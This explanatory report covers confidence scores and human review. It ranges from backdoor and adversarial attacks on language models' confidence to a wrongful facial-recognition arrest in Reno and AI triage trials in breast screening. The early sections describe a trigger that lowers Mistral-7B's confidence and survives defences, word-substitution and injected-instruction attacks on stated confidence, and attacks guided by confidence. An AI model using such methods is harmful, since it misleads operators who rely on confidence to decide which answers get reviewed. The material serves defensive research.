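Three defences did little to protect Mistral-7B from the attack. It still succeeded every time after more fine-tuning on clean questions, 98% of the time after a filter removed words that looked out of place, and 76.8% of the time after the researchers removed a fifth of the model's weights. A calibration test on ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor, because the model answers those normally.

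Zeng and colleagues tested only a trigger that lowers confidence. Their method can train a model toward any pattern of probabilities, so a trigger that raises confidence also seems possible. It would do more harm to a system that uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to review.

### Confidence stated in words

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks on the confidence that language models state in their replies. They ran their main tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. None of these models had received the kind of calibration training described earlier. The questions covered medicine and common misconceptions, and included yes-or-no problems that take several steps of reasoning. The researchers measured stated confidence in four ways, such as asking for it straight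 after the answer or averaging it over several replies.

The attacks searched for small changes to the question that would lower the stated confidence while keeping the meaning similar. Some replaced words with synonyms, some added typing errors, and some also swapped or dropped words.

| Change to the question | Models | Average fall in confidence | Questions where confidence fell | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
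|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 points | 29% | 22% | 35% |
| Words replaced, swapped or dropped | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 43% | 42% | 74% |
| Words replaced, swapped or dropped | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 33% | 27% | 62% |
| Words replaced, swapped or dropped | GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 38% | 13% | 33% |

Where confidence fell, it fell by 11 to 19 points on average, enough to send many accepted answers to review. But the attacks changed answers about as readily as they lowered confidence, and the two effects often occurred on different questions. Typing errors meant to lower GPT-3.5's confidence turned 62% of its right answers to medical questions into wrong ones, while its confidence fell on only 18.5% of all the questions. GPT-3.5 had been right on about 60% of them, so at least half of the newly wrong answers were high-confidence errors, given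 with at least as much confidence as before the attack.

The paper reports that attacks changed up to 100% of right answers, but that figure comes from Llama-3-8B, which was rarely right in those tests even before the attack. In one test, all the published rates are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the model had only seven right answers out of 200 before the attack. Dropping words can also change what a question means, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable replies to a different question.

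In two other experiments, the models' stated confidence depended only weakly on the input. Obadinma and Zhu gave the models film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. Accuracy dropped, but confidence fell by 5% at most. Obadinma and Zhu call this robustness, but it is a failure for an operator who reviews only answers below a confidence threshold, because the new mistakes pass unreviewed. The two researchers also deleted words from questions, starting with the most important. Answers changed more and more often, yet average confidence stayed within 15% of its starting level even when most of the question was gone.

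Telling the model how confident to be had a much larger effect. Outsiders could include such an instruction in documents or messages that a model reads.

Obadinma and Zhu also searched for sets of words that would lower a model's confidence on any question when added to its system prompt. The best set lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 29.5 points in one test, but the average drop was 10.3 points for that model and only 1.6 for GPT-3.5. As a control, they added random words related to uncertainty. These lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by only 0.3 points but changed 45% of its correct answers, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5.

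They tried four defences against a version of this attack that used more natural wording. Two of them reworded or randomly altered the prompt before the model saw it, to break up the added words, but this also changed the model's confidence on prompts that nobody had attacked. One of the two, SmoothLLM, did so for 72% to 100% of these prompts. The other two were filters for suspicious text, and in most cases they let the majority of the attacks through.

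### Confidence as a guide for the attacker

Someone attacking a commercial chat model usually sees only its answers. If a small change to the input doesn't alter the answer, the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. With a confidence score, the attacker can tell, because a fall in confidence suggests that the answer is closer to changing.

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, built an attack that replaced words with synonyms and used the model's stated confidence to decide which replacements to keep. They compared it with three unguided attacks, which used only the model's answers. For each case, the table gives the share of right answers that their attack and the best unguided attack turned wrong. It is sorted by the model's ECE before any attack.

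| Model and task | ECE | Best unguided attack | Guided attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, yes-or-no questions | 0.049 | 29.7% | 45.7% | 16.0 points |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 0.122 | 26.4% | 38.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 0.126 | 9.7% | 19.7% | 10.0 points |
| Mistral-7B, yes-or-no questions | 0.130 | 31.0% | 39.3% | 8.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 0.138 | 26.7% | 30.7% | 4.0 points |
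| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.154 | 16.1% | 17.9% | 1.9 points |

The attacker gained more from seeing a model's confidence when the model was better calibrated. Formento and colleagues expected well-calibrated models to be easier to attack in this way, and the order of the gains fits that exactly. The exact fit is probably partly luck, since there were only six cases with about 500 texts in each. The differences between the ECEs in the middle of the table are also too small to mean much.

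The guided attack was also fast, with successful attempts averaging between 11 and 43 queries. Against Llama-3-8B on film reviews, it needed about 26, compared with 83 for the strongest unguided attack.

An attacker can also keep replacing words after the answer changes. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly judged a film review to be positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing two words raised that score to 0.78, which changed the answer but would have left it below a review threshold of 0.95. Replacing two more raised the score to 0.97, so the wrong answer would have passed. The altered reviews had to stay close to the originals by an automatic measure of meaning, but a human reader might not always agree that the meaning was unchanged. The attacks also made the texts read less naturally.

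Formento and colleagues conclude that asking a model for its confidence may conflict with robustness. This is a problem for operators because honest users need the confidence to know which answers to check. Showing a rough level instead of a number may not help much, since the attack worked with only five levels, from "lowest" to "highest", combined over several guesses. Hiding the confidence doesn't help either if users can ask the model for it.

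A typed decision model gives its operator more control, because the program can use the probability to decide which outputs go to review without showing it to the sender. An attacker might still learn something from which messages get a slow, human reply. Operators could also watch for senders who submit many slightly different versions of the same text, though an attack that succeeds within a few dozen tries leaves little time to notice.

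### Models trained for calibration

A search found no 2026 tests of these attacks on language models trained with calibration rewards. The closest evidence is the attack on Jev described earlier, which made most of Jev's correct decisions wrong. Jev was also trained for calibration, but it doesn't reason in writing or state its confidence in words.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) suggests why reasoning may be a weak point. The researchers studied Qwen3 models that reason before choosing an option, and measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. Before any calibration training, they replaced a model's reasoning on one question with reasoning that it had written for another question and that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, with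 a probability still very close to 1. Its confidence reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to an option, even when the reasoning was for a different question. An attacker whose text can steer the reasoning might therefore make the model give a wrong answer with full confidence.

Yaldiz and colleagues then trained the models to give less extreme probabilities when they were wrong. The largest improvement was on common-sense questions, where ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.24 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Calibration also improved on data sets the models had not trained on. But unfamiliar data sets are a milder test than inputs an attacker has chosen because the training fails on them.

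Calibration training may also give attackers more room to raise a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lower it. They think attacks that raise it are possible but expect them to achieve less, because ordinary models are already very confident. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model like the Llama that Guo and colleagues trained, which stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers after training. An attacker could try to raise its confidence in those answers.

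## An arrest in Reno and experiments on trust in confident AI

The attacks on language models aim to make people act on a wrong output, but this can also happen without an attacker, as it did at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. Early on September 17, 2023, the casino's facial recognition software wrongly matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. A police officer arrested Killinger, although the name on his driving licence was different from the banned man's.

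The fullest account is Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), which Killinger's lawyer filed in federal court against the officer, Richard Jager. It gives only one side, but it quotes Jager's body camera footage with time stamps, and those quotations are better evidence than its claims about his motives. The complaint calls the banned man M.E.

### What the officer knew

According to the complaint, Killinger had been playing craps for a few hours with a casino player's card in his own name. A guard called him "Mike", looked at his licence and apologised for bothering him. Moments later, other guards handcuffed him and took him to the security office. They told Jager that the software had found a 100 percent match.

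Jager was holding Killinger's licence, a Real ID, which Nevada issues only to people who bring proof of identity, such as a passport or birth certificate. He compared it with M.E.'s. M.E. was five years older than Killinger and about 50 pounds lighter, and his eyes were hazel, not blue. Killinger's licence allowed him to drive tankers, school buses and double trailers, and M.E.'s did not. Killinger asked Jager to check this difference, and the camera recorded Jager confirming it. A police records check found that both licences were valid and that neither man had ever been arrested.

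Killinger also offered to show a pay stub from his car. The complaint alleges that Jager refused to look at it or at any other identification.

Jager told Killinger that he might have a double, and told a jail employee that he partly believed Killinger. But he also said that such systems were usually reliable and had helped the police catch murder suspects. To explain the second licence, he suggested to his supervisor that Killinger had a contact at the state's motor vehicle department. The supervisor favoured arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints. Jager booked him as "John Doe", saying that he couldn't issue the usual citation to someone he couldn't identify.

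At the jail, a fingerprint search confirmed that Killinger was who he said he was. Prosecutors still charged him with trespassing, now under his own name, and the case came up for trial that November. The charge was eventually dropped. The complaint accuses Jager of fabricating evidence, in part by writing that Killinger had presented "conflicting identification".

Accounts differ on how strong the match was and how long Killinger was held. Some put the match at 99.9%, but the camera recorded Jager telling Killinger, his own supervisor and other officers that it was 100 percent, so that is the figure he acted on. The recording doesn't establish what number the casino's software displayed. The complaint puts the time in custody at eleven hours, about one and a half with Jager and nine and a half in jail, while Wilkins gives twelve in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*.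 Neither figure covers the whole episode, which lasted about 13 hours, from when the guards handcuffed Killinger at about 3 a.m. until the jail released him at about 4:10 p.m.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The casino settled a separate lawsuit with Killinger for an undisclosed sum. In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du let him add the City of Reno to the case against Jager. According to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, she also found that Jager has qualified immunity for the arrest itself. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Claims against Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence continue.

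Jager has since changed his view of the arrest. He took full responsibility in a January 2026 deposition, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He reportedly testified that an arrest based on facial recognition needs corroboration and that this one had none. This Is Reno (2026) reported that he also acknowledged having received no training in the technology. He said the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification.

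The city's liability now depends on how it trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). By September, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, were supporting Killinger (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*).

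Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests this way. In August 2026, Killinger asked the court for the names of 168 other people whom police had cited or taken away after the Peppermill's software identified them. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged* (Conneller, 2026) reports that the city objects on privacy grounds and says that only 16 of these incidents happened before Killinger's arrest. It is still unknown how many of the 168 matches were wrong.

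A judge in Kentucky has taken a stricter view of a similar arrest. Police in Florence jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, the judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The ruling does not bind the court in Nevada.

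### What a match score measures

Facial recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. The match score measures how similar the lists are. A vendor can put the score on any scale. If the scale ends at 100%, a score of 100% means only that the faces are as similar as the scale can record.

A calibrated confidence would instead give the chance that the match is right. Producing such a number would require collecting many matches with the same score and checking how many were right. As Biometric Update points out, no algorithm can match a face with complete certainty. Nobody has publicly identified the vendor of the casino's software, and nothing in the court papers suggests that its scores were calibrated. The arrest is therefore evidence about how people scrutinise a confident output, not about how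 well calibration works.

The chance that a match is right also depends on how many faces the software compares. Suppose that a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against photographs of 1,000 banned people, which makes 10 million comparisons. If two different people reach the alarm score in only one comparison in a million, the software will still raise ten false alarms a day. If one banned person comes in each day and always sets off the alarm, then

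chance that an alarm is right = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 9%

The table repeats the calculation for a more accurate system and for a casino where banned people rarely return.

| False alarms | One banned visitor a day | One banned visitor a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million comparisons | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 million comparisons | 91% | 25% |

All four alarms could show the same score, so a guard can't tell from the score alone whether to expect one error in eleven alarms or hundreds of errors for each correct match.

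### Why a second look at the photographs added little

Jager checked the match by comparing the photographs himself and found the faces strikingly similar. He told Killinger that the "fancy computer" had reached the same conclusion as his own "feeble human brain". But the software had picked out Killinger because he looked like M.E., so anyone who compared their faces would probably have seen a resemblance. Jager was judging mostly the same evidence as the software, like a second language model that shares the first one's errors.

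The same problem affects eyewitnesses. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* describes how software matched Robert Dillon to grainy footage of a man who had tried to lure a child. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. Dillon argues in his lawsuit that the lineup was unreliable because false matches tend to look like the suspect, which misleads witnesses.

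Knowing the software's result can also change how similar two faces seem. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate pairs of faces, some labeled with an earlier decision by a person or a computer. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from different ones. A wrong "match" label therefore makes a false match more likely even when the person looks just as carefully.

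Height, weight, eye colour and the valid licence were better evidence because the software had not used them to select Killinger. How much they should have counted depends on how certain the match was to begin with:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he is M.E. ÷ chance of the evidence if he is not)

Suppose the match had really been 99% certain, or odds of 99 to 1. Suppose also that one banned person in 1,000 could produce a valid licence with his own photograph and another name, while any innocent visitor could produce a valid licence. The odds would fall to 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1, a 9% chance that Killinger was M.E. If the match were 100% certain, the odds would be infinite and no evidence could lower them. Any contrary evidence would then need another explanation, such as a contact at the motor vehicle department.

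Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied it in a simulated flight task. People with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Jager's reliance on the match over a valid licence resembles the second error, although a supervisor's advice and a departmental custom also supported his decision.

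### Experts and confident wording

Professional training only partly protects people from trusting an AI that is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians what the biased model had based its predictions on did not significantly help. Radiologists also tend to follow an AI's wrong suggestions when they read mammograms.

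The wording of a language model's answer can lead people to trust it, as the number did in Reno. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that models rarely expressed doubt unless asked. When the models were prompted to state how sure they were, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers with or without expressions of certainty, so a plain statement seems to be enough for people to accept an answer.

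Expressions of doubt can reduce this reliance. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some of the search engine's wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

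Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But a wrong answer would still come with a confident explanation if the model's internal confidence in it was high.

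None of these experiments used a language model trained with calibration rewards. They show how people respond to advice expressed with confidence or doubt, regardless of what produced it.

### The benefit and cost of calibrated scores

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), compared the effects of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores on 184 people solving logic puzzles with advice from an AI. Calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, while miscalibrated scores improved it by only 2%. This is good evidence that calibration makes advice more useful, at least on puzzles, but an average gain may not show how people handle confident answers that are wrong.

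A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A perfectly calibrated AI answers 1,000 questions, 500 with 0.95 confidence and 500 with 0.60 confidence. A person has time to work out 500 answers and must accept the AI's answer for the rest. Working alone, the person is right 75% of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

| | Right answers | Confident errors corrected, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
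| Person sees no scores and works on 500 questions at random | 763 | 9 |
| Person sees the scores and works on the 500 doubtful questions | 850 | 0 |

The scores lead to almost 90 more right answers because the person focuses on where the AI is weakest. For the same reason, the person no longer corrects any of the AI's confident errors. If the AI had stated 0.95 for every answer, the result would be the same as in the first row.

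The example assumes people keep trusting the scores, but experience can change that. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people an AI's confidence in its answers and had them bet money on whether the answers were right. Even a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust and their betting results, and both recovered very slowly. Right answers with low confidence also did harm, though of a different kind.

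That study examined bursts of miscalibrated answers, but a calibrated system will also sometimes be confidently wrong. Someone who reads 20 answers with a confidence of 0.95 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error. If users react to that error as the players did, they may start to ignore a system whose scores are accurate and lose much of the benefit that the AAAI study measured.

The players could lose trust because they found out whether each answer was right, but the Reno police often had no such feedback. Jager told Killinger that a trespasser would normally just get a citation, which involves no fingerprint check. According to the complaint, Killinger would have received one if he had said he was M.E. The error came to light because he kept denying that he was M.E.

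## Breast screening that gives low-risk scans one reader

Unlike the police in Reno, who seldom learned whether a face match had been wrong, breast screening programmes learn about many of the cancers they miss because the women later develop symptoms, sometimes two years later. Researchers in Sweden used these later diagnoses to test whether radiologists could safely spend less time on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) that an AI system rated as low-risk. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), involved about 106,000 women.

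### How the trial divided the work

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

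The radiologists could see the score as they read. On scans scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the scan themselves. They were told to recall women for further tests if their scans ranked in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI.

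The score ranks scans by risk and is not a probability of cancer. The trial's papers call the scale calibrated, but they mean only that it should put about a tenth of all scans at each score. Even that held only loosely, since 21% of scans scored 1. The actual chance of finding cancer at each level emerged from the results for the first 80,000 women, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, published as a safety check:

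| AI score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that speed, it would take about 100 hours to find one cancer among the scans scoring 1 to 7, and about four hours among those scoring 8 or 9.

### Interval cancers as a delayed check

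An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

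Interval cancers are diagnosed regardless of the AI's score or how many radiologists read the scan. Swedish cancer registries record these diagnoses, so the researchers could link them to the women in the trial. Operators who use a review threshold normally have no information about errors among the outputs they accept, but here the registries provided it.

The check is imprecise, because some tumours grow after the scan and others don't show up on a mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed, 19 had left no visible sign, and 19 had shown only slight signs. The check also leaves out slow-growing cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screening.

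### Results

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
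| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is just below 20%, the largest increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the result counts as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse. It does not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes it as one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the absolute difference, from 0.70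 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

Even an 18% increase in interval cancers could mean a larger percentage rise in avoidable misses. Estimates suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. If a quarter of the control group's 93 interval cancers were avoidable misses, that is about 23. An 18% increase would add 17 interval cancers, and if all of them were avoidable misses, that number would rise by about 70%.

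The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of it may have come from finding extra cancers rather than preventing interval cancers. Random groups of equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI seems to have found many cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. If it had found 65 of these and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 77.9% (327 of 420), which would account for more than half of the gain.

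Finding such cancers early may help the women, or it may lead to treatment of some cancers that would never have harmed them. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 had not invaded surrounding tissue, and none of these was of the lowest grade, the kind least likely to need treatment.

### Cancers with low scores

A cancer on a scan that scored 1 to 9 is the trial's equivalent of a high-confidence error, because the low score meant that only one radiologist read the scan. Of the first 244 cancers found in the AI group, 36 were on such scans, and the single radiologist found them despite the low scores. Cancers that the radiologist also missed could be found only later, as interval cancers, and neither the abstract of the final results nor the press release breaks those down by score.

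The best substitute is a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 scans from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each scan without AI, and the researchers knew which women later developed interval cancers.

| AI score | Cancers the radiologists had found | Interval cancers |
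|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 32 (4%) | 61 (31%) |
| 8–9 | 63 (9%) | 49 (25%) |
| 10 | 642 (87%) | 90 (45%) |

More than half of the interval cancers had a score below 10, compared with 13% of the cancers that the radiologists found. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that 60% of 305 interval cancers in another sample scored below 10. The AI and the radiologists therefore tend to miss the same cancers, at least partly because some were not visible to anyone.

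In Larsen and colleagues' data, 99.8% of the scans that the AI scored from 1 to 9 were not followed by cancer. An AI that called every scan normal would have done nearly as well on this measure, because 99.2% of all the scans were free of cancer.

A newer version of Transpara corrected mainly the errors that radiologists would have caught anyway. The number of radiologist-detected cancers with scores of 1 to 7 fell from 32 to 10, while the number of interval cancers with those scores rose from 61 to 67. A developer who tested the update only on cancers that screening had found would have seen a large improvement and missed the lack of progress on interval cancers.

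Some types of cancer may be more likely than others to get low scores. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the control group), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI scores these cancers too low, but an earlier study did not support this, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

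### Why less review did no measurable harm

One radiologist still read each low-score scan, and radiologists sometimes disagreed with the AI. In the interim results, they recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9. In 114 of these cases, the reason was a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump. The AI saw only the images, so these symptoms were independent evidence.

The trial also removed the second reader from scans where that reader would find few additional cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 in a group the size of MASAI's. If 15% of those were on scans scoring 1 to 9, the same share as among cancers found in the interim results, a single reader would miss three or four. The number could be larger, since cancers that only one of two readers notices are probably fainter and may score lower. Second readers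 in this region can also see the first reader's verdict, which makes their opinions less independent.

The AI's marks probably helped radiologists find more cancers on scans scoring 8 to 10. This makes the overall result harder to interpret, because the trial reduced review for most scans while adding a detection aid for others. If the Norwegian proportions applied to the control group's 93 interval cancers, about 51 would follow scores of 1 to 9 and 42 would follow a score of 10. If the AI's help had halved the 42 to 21, the other 61 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers would have followed scores of 1 to 9. That would be an increase of a fifth among the scans that received less review.

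A further analysis could settle this. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is running the AI on the control group's scans to compare radiologists' performance at the same scores with and without AI. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier scans.

Close monitoring limited how much harm could go unnoticed. The researchers could have stopped the trial if screening with AI had found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women by the interim check, but it found 6.1. They also watched for a fall in the recall rate, which might have meant that radiologists were overlooking cancers. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, so a programme with less experienced readers might get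 different results.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's scores to influence radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But a radiologist who expects a scan to be normal may also overlook a cancer on it, much as people in the experiments on confident advice followed wrong suggestions. Lång and colleagues found no sign of a harmful effect, but warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI more over time.

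A much larger German study gives some reason for that concern. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system called Vara, which tagged more than half of all scans as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag.

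When at least one radiologist could see the tags, screening found 20 cancers on 154,891 scans tagged as normal. In the control group, where the AI made the same assessments but nobody saw them, screening found 25 on 107,164. At that rate, it would have found 36 in the AI group. Chance may explain much of the gap, and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the two sets of scans may have differed. Radiologists also recalled women with these scans slightly more often in the AI group, which would be unexpected if they were simply trusting the tag.

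### Leaving low-score scans unread

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested removing the remaining reader in a trial in Córdoba, Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. They applied two strategies to the scans of the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, scans that Transpara scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Both strategies ran in parallel, so every woman's scans still had human review.

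The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without AI. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recall. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 cancers were found only with AI and 24 only without it. Eleven of those 24 were on the 19,917 scans that the AI strategy left unread.

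ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by Transpara's maker, compares those 11 cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI. The AI strategy also missed 13 cancers on scans that radiologists did read, so the fair comparison is 24 with 54. The page adds that in 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two readers had noticed the cancer. A single reader chosen at random would therefore have caught about six of the 11, so going from two readers to one would have lost about as many cancers as going from one to none.

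Nine of the 11 cancers were on tomosynthesis scans, which build up a three-dimensional image of the breast. The rate was about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans, compared with one per 5,000 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, and the difference may arise only because tomosynthesis shows radiologists more cancers. But the same low score seems to have carried a different risk on each type of scan, so a single cutoff for both would hide the difference.

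Eisemann and colleagues also simulated leaving every scan tagged as normal unread. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Neither this simulation nor the Córdoba trial shows how many cancers on low-score scans went undetected, because the simulation counts only cancers found at screening and, according to OncoDaily, the trial's design could not assess interval cancers. Transpara's maker says that regulators in the United States and Europe have not approved the software for use without a human reader.

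### Warning radiologists about scans they have passed

The German system also had a safety net for scans that a radiologist judged normal but the AI rated highly suspicious. An alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had cancer. Some of these cancers would have been found without the alert, because a second radiologist also read each scan.

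*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. The two radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the AI could not influence their first judgement. Any scan that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a group discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI risk scores were high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that those who had MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". MRI can reveal cancers that do not show up on a mammogram, so it adds evidence that rereading the mammogram could not. But the offer depends on the AI score, so a woman with cancer whose score is low would not receive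 the extra scan.

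## Checking a random share of the confident outputs

A review system that checks only low-confidence outputs has the same kind of gap as the Swedish MRI trial, which offered no extra scan to women with low AI scores. An operator can close the gap by giving every output some chance of being checked, with a higher chance when confidence is low or an error would do a lot of harm.

In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, people review the 20,000 doubtful ones and the system accepts the other 80,000, of which 1,600 are wrong. Suppose the operator also checks a random 1% of the accepted outputs. At sixty reviews an hour, the 800 extra checks take about 13 hours, compared with 333 hours for the doubtful outputs.

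| | Accepted outputs | Checked | Errors the checks should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 76,000 | 760 | 0.8 |
| Weak group | 4,000 | 40 | 15.2 |
| Total | 80,000 | 800 | 16 |

The 16 errors in 800 checked outputs look normal, because a confidence of 0.98 implies a 2% error rate. But about 15 of them come from the weak group. A reviewer who reads the errors side by side may notice a shared feature, such as a language or a product name. The operator can then count every checked output with that feature and find that about 15 of 40 were wrong, compared with one of the other 760. With only 40 checks, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 54%, but even 23% is far above 2%. Reviewing the whole group would take 67 hours, find 1,524 errors and leave 76 among the accepted outputs.

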